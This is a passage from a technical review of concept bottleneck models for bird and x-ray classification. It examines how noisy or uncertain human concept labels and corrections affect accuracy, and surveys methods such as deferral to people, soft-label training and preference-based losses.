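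The strongest practical argument for class-level labels is that they remove such mistakes. In the audit, training on class-level labels raised accuracy at identifying birds by 14 percentage points for the CBM and 9 for the CEM.

Training on class-level labels didn't make the models worse at predicting what workers recorded about individual photographs. The CBM trained on them matched 81.1% of the workers' answers, compared with 80.0% for the one trained on those answers. Much of what a worker records about a typical bird follows from its species, and the voted labels contain fewer random errors. Models trained on workers' answers matched the class-level labels 84% of the time, more often than they matched the workers' answers. They had apparently averaged out some of the random errors without a vote.

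Class-level labels are a reasonable way to train a species classifier from careless annotations. But when researchers use the same labels to simulate a person correcting the model, the accuracy gained by ignoring unusual birds looks like a benefit of human correction.

### Variation without any mistakes

Researchers can't separate real variation from workers' mistakes in CUB, but they can in synthetic data. Shin and colleagues created 100 classes with 100 concepts each and gave every class a fixed list of values, about 80% of them absent. The classes came in pairs whose lists differed in only two concepts. For each example, they flipped each concept with probability d and generated the input from the changed list, so every correction was true. If they flipped "black wing" from present to absent, for instance, the example really lacked a black wing.

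As d rose, the species error increased both before and after correction, and corrections became less effective. At d = 30%, the rules for choosing which concepts to correct also lost much of their advantage. Correcting the most uncertain concept first did worse than other rules, probably because the model's uncertainty no longer indicated where it was wrong.

A short calculation shows why even a perfect corrector can't repair this. Two paired classes differ in two concepts. If the program reverses both, the example looks exactly like the other class. If it reverses one, the evidence is tied, and a guess is wrong half the time. Considering only these two classes, the lowest possible error is

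d² + ½ × 2d(1 − d) = d

When d is 10%, a model with the correct values of all 100 concepts still confuses the pair 10% of the time. Class-level labels would remove this error from the test by changing the reversed values back to the class's usual ones, but they would not make the examples any easier to tell apart.

Real birds vary less randomly. A female red-winged blackbird differs from the male in many attributes at once, and other females look much like her. A second stage trained on separate attribute lists for males and females could learn both forms, so natural variation may do less damage than the same number of random reversals. However, class-level labels provide only one of these lists.

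### Changing one attribute of a bird

If a model predicts concepts by recognising the species, it should fail on a bird that has one attribute its species never has. No ordinary photograph shows a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, so Bader and colleagues generated such pictures for *SUB*.

An image generator prompted for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown tends to draw a normal Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated that image together with a second one, of any bird with a yellow crown. They kept the two similar in the early steps, let them diverge later and discarded the second. For each combination of species and attribute, they made 500 images, used a model that answers questions about pictures to check the new attribute, and kept the best 50. Four volunteers then checked samples, and the team removed unreliable attributes and combinations. The benchmark has 38,400 images covering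 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 attributes.

Only 17 of those attributes are among CUB's usual 112, so the tests of CBMs used those 17. The table shows how often models marked the new attribute as present and the replaced one as absent.

| Model and training labels | New attribute found | Old attribute dropped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
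| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
| Independent CBM, image-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% |
| Joint CBM, image-level | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that no model found the new attribute as often as a coin toss would. This comparison is a little unfair, because a model that marks most attributes absent will do badly in the first column and well in the second. One CBM trained separately for each concept scored 0.39% in the first and 100% in the second. The average of the two columns, which Bader and colleagues don't calculate, is a fairer measure. Three of the four CBMs still average slightly below 50%, but the CEM is clearly above it.

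The comparison with CUB is more damaging. The independent CBM trained on class-level labels got 96.7% of concepts right on ordinary CUB photographs, but still marked the replaced attribute as present in almost half of the altered pictures. For one Blue Jay with a yellow crown, a model predicted exactly the class-level attributes of a Blue Jay, including a blue crown. People had no such difficulty, although they had presumably never seen these birds either.

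Bader and colleagues also measured how well class-level labels describe real photographs for these 17 attributes. Where the vote had marked an attribute as present, only 57.5% of the workers' labels agreed. This is much lower than the 82% for all concepts, because most concepts are absent and agreement on absent ones is easier. So in more than 40% of the cases where a simulated corrector sets one of these attributes to "present", the worker who looked at the photograph had recorded something different.

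Training on image-level labels made the CBMs better at dropping the old attribute but worse at finding the new one, so class-level labels are not the only cause of the problem. Most Blue Jays have blue crowns, so a model trained on either kind of label can still learn to predict the crown's color from the rest of the bird.

General image-and-text models, which learn from captioned pictures rather than CUB's labels, made similar mistakes in a 2025 test. They had to choose one option from each group of attributes, and random guessing would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time. The best model, EVA-CLIP, picked it in 46.8% of the pictures, compared with 92.4% for people. Every model chose the old attribute in at least 18.3% of the pictures, about twice the rate expected by chance.

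## Tests with answers from real people

People recognised the swapped attributes in SUB's pictures far better than any model did, but nobody used their answers to correct a model. To test human correction, researchers have to feed people's answers into a program and check whether the program's final answer improves. Researchers did this with birds a decade before Koh and colleagues simulated it with stored labels.

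### Twenty questions about a bird

*Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) describes a program that identifies a bird with help from someone who doesn't know the species. The program analyses a photograph, asks the person about visible attributes one at a time, and updates its guess after each reply, allowing for wrong answers. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) extends the program and tests it on CUB, first with crowd workers' stored answers and then with people using it live.

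At each step, the program has a probability for every species. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, H, which is 0 if it is certain of one species and about 7.6 bits if all 200 are equally likely. For each question it could ask, it calculates how far the reply should reduce this uncertainty on average:

Information gain = H(species) − Σᵤ P(u) × H(species | u)

Here u stands for a possible reply, and P(u) is the estimated probability that the person will give it. A question scores well if it divides the remaining species evenly and people answer it reliably. The program often asked whether the bird had a perching-like shape, which splits the species fairly evenly, and whether its underparts were yellow, which people tend to answer consistently. A later rule divides the information gain by the average time people take to answer.

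The program then uses the reply to update the probability of each species with Bayes' rule. It estimates from crowd workers' answers how often people give each reply for each species, so "brown" makes a grey species less likely without ruling it out. In a CBM, the same reply would instead replace the model's score.

These reply frequencies depend on the species, not the photograph. Branson and colleagues justify this by assuming a species has fixed attributes, but the frequencies also capture variation within a species. If 40% of the workers who described black terns reported white underparts, the program would treat "white" as a fairly normal reply for a black tern.

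### Perfect answers and real answers

Branson and colleagues ran the program without computer vision to isolate the effect of the replies. When the simulated user always answered according to the species' listed attributes, the program identified every bird within 8 yes-or-no questions. That is close to the minimum, since 7 such answers can distinguish at most 128 species.

With crowd workers' real answers, the same program levelled off at about 20% accuracy. It treated every answer as correct, so one answer that contradicted the list permanently eliminated the right species. Ordinary levels of error could explain this result. Average agreement with the list was 82% in the later audit of CUB, and if each of eight answers had that chance of matching, all eight would match about 20% of the time. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because the program chose from all 312 attributes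 and the audit covered 112.

Once the program used the learned reply frequencies, its accuracy kept rising with more questions, although it needed many more than with perfect answers. In one example, the replies described a bird as mainly red, with a red belly and a black breast. The bird was mainly white and black, with a white belly and a white and red breast, but the program still identified it correctly.

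These simulations also assumed that a user would recognise the right species as soon as the program suggested it. In the live test, 27 people each identified ten randomly chosen CUB photographs and decided for themselves when to accept a suggestion. The screen showed the ten most likely species alongside each question, so users saw these predictions before answering.

Twenty of the users had no experience with birds or with the program. They identified 54% of the birds correctly and took an average of 74 seconds per bird. The vision software of the time was about 30% accurate on its own, so their answers probably helped. But the independent CBM of 2020 identified 76% of CUB's birds without help, so answers of this quality might add much less to a newer model.

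Three expert birders, two of them among the best in the world, got 93% right in an average of 32 seconds. This doesn't show that experts describe attributes more accurately. Branson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to novices' lack of knowledge about species, which led them, for example, to accept a similar but wrong sparrow. An expert could also recognise a bird at once and select it without relying on the questions. And everyone was asked to balance accuracy against speed, so some users may have knowingly accepted a doubtful answer.

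Five users also tried an online field guide, whatbird.com, which took them 219 seconds per bird. Their mistakes there were about twice as far from the right species in the biological classification. The field guide treats users' answers as exact, but it also lacks computer vision, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from allowing for human error.

### Simulating a person who is unsure

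Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, directly studied people's uncertainty in CBMs and CEMs. They let a correction be a soft label, a probability such as 0.7 for "black wing", instead of a yes or no. The model then uses 0.7 in place of its own score.

They started with simulated uncertainty, using a dataset they call UMNIST. Each example contains ten handwritten digits, all zeros or ones, and the model has to add them up. The concepts are the values of the ten digits. To make a digit ambiguous, the program blends it with a digit of the other kind and gives it a matching soft label. A setting called δ controls how large the blend can be:

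- a zero gets a random label between 0 and δ
- a one gets a random label between 1 − δ and 1

If a zero gets the label 0.3, for instance, its picture is 70% zero and 30% one.

Models trained on labels with no uncertainty benefited much less from uncertain corrections, and the drop was particularly sharp at high uncertainty, as for CEMs at δ = 0.6. Some of that drop may come from errors as well as uncertainty. When δ is at most 0.5, every label stays on the correct side of 0.5. At δ = 0.6, about one label in six falls on the wrong side, and the chance that all ten are correct is only about 16%.

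The results were worse when the models had learned only half of the concepts. Corrections then lowered the accuracy of CBMs, and uncertainty lowered it further. CEMs did better.

Collins and colleagues also used CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays labelled with 14 concepts. The models predicted one of these, "No Finding", from the other 13. Even a little simulated uncertainty made corrections noticeably less useful. CheXpert itself marks about 5% of its labels "uncertain", and the researchers used these marks in a separate test. Corrections worked better when they gave uncertain labels a value above 0, because the model could then distinguish uncertainty from absence. The standard CUB procedure sets hidden parts to 0, so the model can't distinguish them from absent ones.

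No radiologist supplied corrections in these tests. Collins and colleagues also warn that an "uncertain" mark in CheXpert may reflect the label extraction method rather than a doctor's uncertainty.

UMNIST has a similar problem, because a person looking at a digit that is 30% one may not give it a 30% chance of being a one. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 crowd workers relabel digits, with about six people judging each picture. The majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits but about 33% of artificially ambiguous ones. The ambiguous digits were made with a different method than UMNIST's, so this isn't a direct test. But Pavlovic and colleagues also cite earlier evidence against UMNIST's assumption that people label blended images in proportion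 to the blend.

### Turning "probably" into a number

CUB's ratings of "guessing", "probably" and "definitely" record real uncertainty, but they must be converted to numbers before a model can use them, and nobody asked the workers what probability they meant by "probably". Collins and colleagues tried several values and found that the choice sometimes greatly changed how accurately models identified species.

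They also had to decide which options the uncertainty applied to. Suppose a worker says that a wing is "probably" grey, which the program treats as 70%. Under what they call broad uncertainty, grey gets 0.7 and every other colour gets 0.3. Six wing colours remain among CUB's 112 concepts, so the values add up to 2.2, as if the wing were expected to have more than two colours.

Narrow uncertainty spreads a worker's doubt over only the plausible alternatives. For example, a worker may be sure that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether to call it dagger-like or pointed. The program could then set "dagger" to 0.7, "pointed" to 0.3 and "rounded" to 0. Assuming broad uncertainty made corrections substantially less useful, probably because it understated how certain the workers were.

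Corrections worked much better when Collins and colleagues averaged the soft labels over all the workers who had described a species. Averaging removes some individual mistakes, but part of the improvement may come from the averaged labels revealing the species, as ordinary class-level labels do.

### Asking people for probabilities

Collins and colleagues collected a new set of labels, CUB-S, to avoid guessing what workers meant. They recruited 89 crowd workers through the website Prolific. Each worker described two bird photographs using all 28 groups of concepts, which gave 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 soft annotations. Some photographs went to more than one worker, so there were fewer than 178 different photographs.

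The photographs in CUB-S were harder than usual: CBMs and CEMs had both misidentified about half of them in all four training runs. This makes CUB-S useful for studying cases in which a model needs help, but its results may exaggerate how hard people find ordinary bird photographs.

For each group, a worker saw the photograph and the list of options, selected every option that seemed plausible, and dragged a bar to set a probability for each. If a bird's back was out of view, the worker could spread the probability over several colours. The program used these answers as corrections later, so the workers were not reacting to a model's scores.

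The soft labels often contained more detail than the class-level labels, especially for the colour of the upperparts. But workers rarely chose "buff", even when it was appropriate, and some gave poorly judged probabilities for the shape of a partly hidden wing. Answers for the same photograph varied considerably between workers, particularly for wing shape and pattern.

Workers also assigned substantial probability to attributes that Koh and colleagues had removed from the list. A model with the usual 112 concepts can't use that part of their answers. Discarding it could make a reasonable description misleading, because a worker who put most of the probability on a removed colour would appear to have reported almost no colour.

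### How well people judged their own uncertainty

Like a model's scores, people's stated probabilities can be well or badly calibrated. Collins and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bands according to the stated probability:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share present in band b − average stated probability in band b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the band and N is the total number of answers. A low value means better calibration.

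Most workers had reasonably low errors, and a few had very high ones. But many attributes are obviously absent, and correct answers on these lower the average error even when a worker is often wrong about the others. Suppose a worker judges 100 attributes and correctly gives 90 of them a probability of 0. She gives the other ten a probability of 1, but three of them are absent. Her calibration error is 0.3 on those ten attributes but only 0.03 on all 100.

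The workers were overconfident in both directions. Attributes they gave low probabilities were present more often than they estimated, and attributes they gave high probabilities were present less often. Collins and colleagues suggest that people save effort by ignoring unlikely options and rounding likely ones up to 100%. The most common answers were indeed 0 and 100. Answers also peaked at 50, the bar's default position, so an answer of 50 may mean only that the worker didn't move the bar.

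Collins and colleagues used CUB's original annotations, averaged over each species, as the correct answers, though they stress that these are not a definitive ground truth. A worker who was rightly certain that an unusual tern had white underparts would seem overconfident by this standard. But the researchers' manual checks also found real mistakes, so the standard can't explain all of the miscalibration.

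The interface may explain some of it. Pavlovic and colleagues cite survey research reporting that people asked to select all the options that apply tend to choose the first plausible one and think less about the rest. This could have led the CUB-S workers to give too many options a probability of 0. Pavlovic and colleagues instead asked people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, partly because people are often poorly calibrated when giving numbers. Answering separately for all 312 bird attributes would take much longer.

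Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 crowd workers for probabilities on small photographs of things such as frogs and trucks. Soft labels made from the probabilities of about six people per photograph worked about as well for training as yes-or-no labels from 51, but each answer took significantly longer. They argue that the extra effort is worthwhile because agreement can hide uncertainty. If every person is 51% sure that a picture shows a truck, they will all answer "truck", and the vote will look unanimous.

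### What the answers did to species predictions

When Collins and colleagues used the CUB-S answers to correct CEMs, some answers improved the species prediction and others made it worse. They plotted accuracy without giving exact values, but the plots show that correcting more concepts could lower it. This differs from the usual tests with an oracle. In the experiments by Shin and colleagues, for example, correcting every concept with class-level labels removed all species errors.

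This happened even when the program chose the concepts under ideal conditions. A rule called Skyline is given the true species and all of the person's answers in advance. At each step, it picks the answer that most increases the probability of the true species. Accuracy rose quickly while Skyline used the most helpful answers, then fell as it used the rest. Upperparts colour was often among the last concepts it chose. No real program could follow this rule, because it would need the true species in advance, but the result shows that many of the answers contained useful information.

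Why the other answers did harm is less clear. Some were mistakes, but others may have been accurate descriptions that didn't match what the model had learned about the species. The way the model handled probabilities also contributed, since models trained on uncertain labels lost less accuracy when given the same human answers.

### Noticing an error, fixing it and being unsure

In the usual example of correcting a CBM, a radiologist notices that the score for "bone spur" is wrong, knows the right value, and is sure enough of her judgment to enter it. An oracle does all three perfectly. The two bird studies tested only parts of this process.

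| | Branson and colleagues, live test | Collins and colleagues, CUB-S |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, including 20 novices and 3 expert birders | 89 crowd workers |
| Birds per person | 10 | 2 |
| Predictions shown | Ten likeliest species | None |
| Who had to find the wrong concepts | Nobody; the program asked questions | Nobody; people described every group |
| Use of each answer | Evidence about the species | Replacement for the model's score |
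| Result | Novices identified 54% of birds, experts 93% | Some answers helped and others did harm |

An invented example shows why the skills need to be measured separately. A model assigns a wing colour to 1,000 birds and gets 100 wrong. A person notices 60 of these mistakes but chooses the right colour for only 45 of them. She also changes 20 colours that were right. There are now 75 wrong colours: 40 she missed, 15 she replaced with another wrong colour, and 20 she introduced. Someone who saw only the fall from 100 to 75 couldn't tell whether she needs help finding errors, telling colours apart or leaving right values alone.

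Someone who notices an error in a single yes-or-no concept can correct it by switching to the only other value. For a group of colours or a graded feature such as a bone spur, the person also has to choose the right replacement.

Neither study measured how well people notice errors. CUB-S gives evidence about the values people supply, but the calibration results don't include a simple error rate for those values. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), in which lay people's corrections made an accurate model worse, measured the effect on the final answer. That effect alone doesn't show whether people missed errors or changed correct values.

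People who often mislabel concepts could still be much more useful for correcting a model if they can tell when they are unsure. Suppose a person is wrong about 20% of concepts overall but feels unsure about a quarter of them, and half of her answers in that quarter are wrong. If she leaves the model's scores unchanged for that quarter, her error rate on the remaining concepts is only 10%. CUB's original workers were much less able to tell when they might be wrong, since their "definitely" answers matched the class-level labels only slightly more often than their less certain ones.

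### From crowd workers to experts

Tests with crowd workers can show whether people understand an interface, use its probability scale sensibly, and agree on ordinary words such as "black", but they are a poor guide to how often a radiologist would misjudge a bone spur. A birder probably has a better sense of "buff" than a Prolific worker, but isn't necessarily better calibrated. Collins and colleagues point out that even an expert may be unable to give the right answer when something blocks the view.

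Experts could also report attributes they have inferred rather than seen. A birder who recognises a crow from its head knows that its wings are black, even if a branch hides them. If she enters "black wing" with complete certainty, her answer will match the class-level label and probably help the model name the species. But her answer depends on her identification of the bird, so if she has mistaken the species, she may enter a whole list of attributes that support her mistake.

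## Methods built for correctors who can be wrong

If even an expert can confidently enter a wrong value, a system that accepts every correction will sometimes perform worse than it would have without one. Researchers have tried to reduce this harm by changing when the system requests corrections, how the model learns from its labels, what those labels record, and how the system handles a correction after receiving it.

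### Learning when to ask

Pugnana and colleagues train the system to predict which questions are worth putting to a person. In their deferring concept bottleneck models, each yes-or-no concept has three possible outputs: "present", "absent" and "ask". If the output is "ask", the system uses the person's value, even if it is wrong. The final species prediction also has an "ask" option, which leaves the answer to the person.

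For each concept, and for the final answer, the aim is to minimise the penalty

[model answers] × [model is wrong] + [model asks] × (λ + [person is wrong])

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Here λ is the penalty for asking a question, not the weight on concepts in a joint model. Asking is worthwhile only if the person's error rate on similar pictures is lower than the model's by more than λ. This is the break-even condition with the penalty added. If the model is wrong on 20% of such pictures and the person on 15%, the system should ask when λ is 0.02 but not when it is 0.10.

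This penalty jumps between fixed values, which makes it very hard to minimise directly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute. In its simplest form, with free questions, the loss for each output is

−log p(right value) − [person is right] × log p(ask)

The probabilities of the three outputs add up to 1, so the two terms compete. Suppose that 90% of a group of similar pictures show a black wing, and that the person labels 80% of them correctly. The loss is lowest when "present", "absent" and "ask" have probabilities in the ratio 0.9 : 0.1 : 0.8, or about 50%, 6% and 44%. "Present" is the most likely output, so the model gives that answer without asking the person. If the person were right 95% of the time, "ask" would be the most likely output.

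Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the original penalty if the predictors for different concepts share no trainable parameters. To meet this condition, they train an image network, freeze it, and then fit each concept's predictor separately.

The method needs a person's answers on the training pictures to learn where she tends to be right, so a system trained on one birder's answers may choose the wrong questions for another. The method also applies the same penalty for asking about a wing as for asking about the species, although Pugnana and colleagues expect people to find concepts easier to label.

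### Simulated people and a perfect species expert

The tests used simulated people and recorded answers. In synthetic data, the simulated people were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. For CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with class labels from people, Pugnana and colleagues had no human answers about concepts, so they treated the person as always right about the 16 concepts. On CUB they did the reverse, generating fallible concept answers from the workers' certainty ratings and treating the person as always right about the species. (Two chart captions in the March 2025 version swap these roles, but the description of the setup is explicit.)

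On CIFAR-10H, with free questions, the system classified 98.4% of the pictures correctly and chose the class itself for about 82% of them. Accuracy was 91.9% when it could ask only about the class and 90.7% when it could ask only about concepts. Asking about both helped because the 16 concepts don't fully separate the classes. For instance, they don't distinguish deer from cats. But the concept values were fixed for each class, so every correct answer about a concept also gave some information about the class.

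The CUB results were less encouraging. When λ, the penalty for asking, was 0.05 or lower, accuracy was close to 100%, but only because the system passed nearly every species decision to someone who was never wrong. At higher values it named most birds itself, 75% of them at λ = 0.10 and 89% at λ = 0.50. Letting it ask about concepts as well made no visible difference to species accuracy at those values, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%.

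Pugnana and colleagues conclude that passing concepts to people who may be wrong has no advantage. That seems too general. A person who is rarely better than a model with 95% concept accuracy should rarely be asked, so the lack of a gain may mean that the system was right to ask rarely. A person with expertise in a few concepts could still help.

In their March 2025 abstract, Pugnana and colleagues wrote that high performance came "at the cost of deferring more to humans". In the version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, they instead wrote that the models achieve it "by deferring only when needed". The near-perfect accuracy on CUB fits the earlier wording better.

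A sensible question can still be a bad one to ask if a person can't easily see the answer. For a picture of a Nelson's Sharp-tailed Sparrow, the system asked about five of the 112 concepts, and the answers corrected its species prediction. Grass partly covered the underparts, the bill wasn't clearly cone-shaped, and the back was hardly visible. The simulated person could still give a useful answer about the back, but a real person might have had to guess.

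What a system learns to ask also depends on which answers count as correct. If a person correctly reports that a particular black tern has white underparts, class-level labels count the answer as wrong. A system trained on those labels would learn not to ask about underparts on the unusual birds where a person's answer would be most informative.

### Asking about the least certain concepts

Asking first about the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5 is simpler, because it doesn't need a record of the person's answers.

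*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this ranking on CUB in 2023. The ranking halved the species error with 12 corrections instead of 43. With 20 corrections, it lowered the error by more than 16 percentage points, compared with fewer than 4 in random order. Sharing the total number of questions across a batch of pictures, so that difficult pictures could get more, worked even better.

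The answers came from stored labels, so they were equally good for easy and difficult concepts, which may not be true of people's answers. Shin and colleagues added random noise to synthetic inputs and found that the number of corrections needed to halve the error rose from 2 at a moderate noise level to 17 at an extreme one. The noise affected only the model, because the program making the corrections still had the true concept values. A person reading those values from the same noisy inputs would have made more mistakes too.

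If people struggle with the same concepts as the model, the uncertainty ranking can put the wrong question first. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities are well calibrated, at 0.5 for a blurred wing and 0.8 for a clearly visible beak, so it is wrong about the wing 50% of the time and about the beak 20% of the time. If a person is wrong about the wing 45% of the time and the beak 2% of the time, asking about the wing reduces the chance of error by 5 percentage points, and asking about the beak reduces it by 18. The ranking would still put the wing first. Choosing better requires an estimate of the person's error rate for each concept, which learning-to-defer methods are designed to provide.

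The source of the uncertainty therefore matters. A model can also be unsure about a clearly visible wing because its training labels were poor, and a person can easily help with that. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* found some evidence of this. When Park and colleagues flipped training labels, greater uncertainty tended to go with a greater loss of accuracy among the most affected concepts, but not among the others. In the model trained with 20% of its labels flipped, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% for five random concepts.

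Shin and colleagues also tried the ranking rules on SkinCon, where the stored corrections are experts' labels for individual photographs. Choosing concepts by the expected change in the answer worked best there, though its lead over random order was smaller than the gains on CUB. For models whose second stage was trained on the first stage's scores, the experts' labels increased the average error whatever the order. Shin and colleagues suggest that 22 concepts may be too few and that replacing scores with yes-or-no values may remove useful information, problems that better ordering can't solve.

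### Training for weights that tolerate small changes

Other methods aim to make the model less sensitive to wrong training labels. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for network weights w with a low loss L. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

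Here ε is the change to the weights and ρ is the largest change allowed. At each step, the program moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The idea is that fitting a mislabelled picture often requires finely tuned weights, which this procedure discourages. Park and colleagues attribute the benefit to the procedure's tendency to keep the final layer's weights and the network's internal activations small.

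The table gives the share of correct final answers with ordinary and sharpness-aware training.

| Training labels flipped | CUB, ordinary | CUB, sharpness-aware | Animals with Attributes 2, ordinary | Animals with Attributes 2, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

On CUB, the gain shrinks from 4.7 points without added errors to 3.9 points when 20% of labels are wrong and 1 point when 40% are. The method therefore looks more like a generally better way to train the model than a specific remedy for bad labels. On the animal data, the gain grows with the error rate, which is better evidence that the method protects against noise.

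Combining the method with corrections helps further. At a 20% error rate on CUB, ten corrections chosen by uncertainty brought the sharpness-aware model to 85.1% and the ordinary one to 82.0%. At a 40% error rate, the two models reached only 12.4% and 10.7%.

When CUB's labels contained errors, sharpness-aware training improved concept scores mostly on the susceptible concepts, those that label errors damage most. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy on these concepts from 39.6% to 43.7%, while accuracy on the others stayed at about 98.6%. Park and colleagues also tested the method on other models at the same error rate. Accuracy on susceptible concepts rose by 3.7 percentage points in a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together, but by only 0.1 in a CEM.

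### Training with soft labels

Sharpness-aware training leaves the labels unchanged, but Collins and colleagues replaced the concept labels with probabilities while still treating the final answers as certain. A half-hidden wing might be labeled 0.7, which trains the model to give an intermediate score and allows its second stage to learn to use one.

They tested this on UMNIST, the digit-adding task in which δ sets the amount of simulated uncertainty. CEMs trained at a δ of 0.2 or 0.4 did better than CEMs trained on fully certain labels when half of the digits received uncertain corrections at a δ of 0.4 or 0.6. So the training labels didn't need to match the corrector's level of uncertainty exactly. Training on uncertain labels also made uncertain corrections more useful on CheXpert, a dataset of chest x-rays.

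Too much uncertainty in training was harmful, and Collins and colleagues describe a "sweet spot". At the extreme, when δ is 1, the label for either a zero or a one can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it contains no information about the digit.

The remedy depends on a label of 0.7 reflecting real ambiguity in the picture. UMNIST is built that way, but ordinary datasets aren't. If an overconfident annotator gives a buff wing a 95% probability of being brown, that soft label is nearly as misleading as a wrong yes-or-no label.

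### Treating a label as better than a guess

Ordinary training treats every stored label as correct. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume only that the stored label is better than the model's own guess. They adapt direct preference optimisation, a method that trains language models on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other.

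For each concept, the program draws a value at random using the model's current probability and compares it with the stored label:

−log σ( log p(stored value) − log p(drawn value) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function. If the two values match, the loss is constant, so the model doesn't change. If they differ, the loss becomes the ordinary one for a yes-or-no concept, −log p(stored value), which moves the model towards the stored label.

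If p is the probability the model gives to the stored value, the average size of an update is proportional to 1 − p in ordinary training and to (1 − p)² in the new method. When p is 0.9, this factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but when p is 0.1, it falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The new method therefore makes the largest proportional cut where the model already agrees with the label, and a wrong label that contradicts a confident, correct prediction still has almost its full effect.

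Penaloza and colleagues prove that label errors shift this method's updates less than they shift ordinary updates. But the proof compares absolute distances, and halving the ordinary loss would also make the shift smaller without changing which weights are best. The experiments are stronger evidence that the method tolerates label errors.

| Model on CUB | Added label errors | Species right, ordinary loss | Species right, preference loss |
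|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | None | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| CBM | Tied to workers' certainty | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| CEM | None | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| CEM | Tied to workers' certainty | 70.4% | 75.7% |

In the rows with added errors, Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels that workers were most certain about, 20% and 30% at the next two levels of certainty, and 40% at the lowest. This is more realistic than a uniform rate, but it probably exaggerates the difference in error rates between certain and uncertain answers. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, "definitely" answers matched the class-level labels only slightly more often than the others did.

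The CBM gets most of its gain even without added errors. The method may simply train a better classifier, or the supposedly clean labels may already have been wrong for many pictures, since class-level labels ignore hidden parts and random cropping during training can hide more of them. Penaloza and colleagues favour the second explanation, but the two are hard to separate on CUB.

In tests with uniformly random flips, CBMs trained with the preference loss lost the least task accuracy. They also still responded well to corrections, except at high error rates such as 40%. All these tests assumed that the species labels were correct, although about 4% of CUB's photographs show a different species from the one on the label. The method's central assumption, that a stored label is better than the model's guess, probably holds for an untrained model, but a well-trained model may be right more often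 than a careless annotator.

The training method also affects how the scores can be used. Suppose the stored labels mark 80% of similar-looking wings as black. Ordinary training settles at a score of 0.80. With the update sizes given above, the preference loss settles at about 0.67, where 0.8 × 0.33² and 0.2 × 0.67² balance. Both scores round to "black", but anyone using Bayes' rule to combine the 0.67 with a person's reply would first have to recalibrate it.

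Less extreme scores can help in deciding which concepts to ask a person about. Penaloza and colleagues covered a bird so that its white underparts were no longer visible. The ordinary model's score for "white underparts" fell from 1.00 to 0.01, a nearly certain prediction that the attribute was absent. The model trained with the preference loss gave 0.53. That score is much better for a hidden part, but ranking concepts by uncertainty would then put this one near the top of the list to ask about. A person looking at the covered bird couldn't answer that question, even though a stored class-level label would supply the correct answer.

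### What better labels cost

Image-level labels would remove the need for a species-wide vote, but in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, switching to CUB's existing image-level labels lowered a CBM's accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2%. Careless answers caused some of this loss, and better annotation could recover it. The rest may have occurred because pictures of the same species no longer shared one concept list, and more careful annotation wouldn't recover that accuracy.

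Having several people label each picture would help to separate the two, but answering CUB's 28 questions once for each of its 11,788 photographs takes about 330,000 answers, and three people per photograph would bring that to almost a million. A smaller sample would be enough to estimate how often people disagree. Adding two more annotators for 500 photographs would require only 28,000 new answers.

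Giving uncertain answers less weight takes less work because CUB already contains certainty ratings. When Saralajew and colleagues trained their small-square model on image-level labels, they weighted answers marked "definitely" at 1, "probably" at 0.75, "guessing" at 0.4 and "not observable" at 0.1. Species could still be recovered from the model's concept scores with only 25% accuracy, compared with 43% after training on class-level labels. Weighting can't do much about confident mistakes, such as when a worker described a bird's body and tail in a picture that showed only its head.

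A "not visible" option deals with hidden parts more directly if the program keeps it separate from "absent". The program can leave hidden parts out of the concept loss during training and keep the model's scores for them during correction instead of setting them to zero, as Shin and colleagues' results suggest. The person making corrections should then be able to see that the score for a hidden wing is inferred from the rest of the bird.

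Separate categories for males, females and young birds, like those in NABirds, would keep some benefits of voting but leave fewer pictures per vote. If workers err 20% of the time and every bird in a category has an attribute, a majority vote would miss that attribute about 0.1% of the time with 24 pictures, 2% with 12 and 10% with 6. The model would also have fewer examples of each form to learn from, so rare plumages might still need image-level labels.

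### Remembering past corrections

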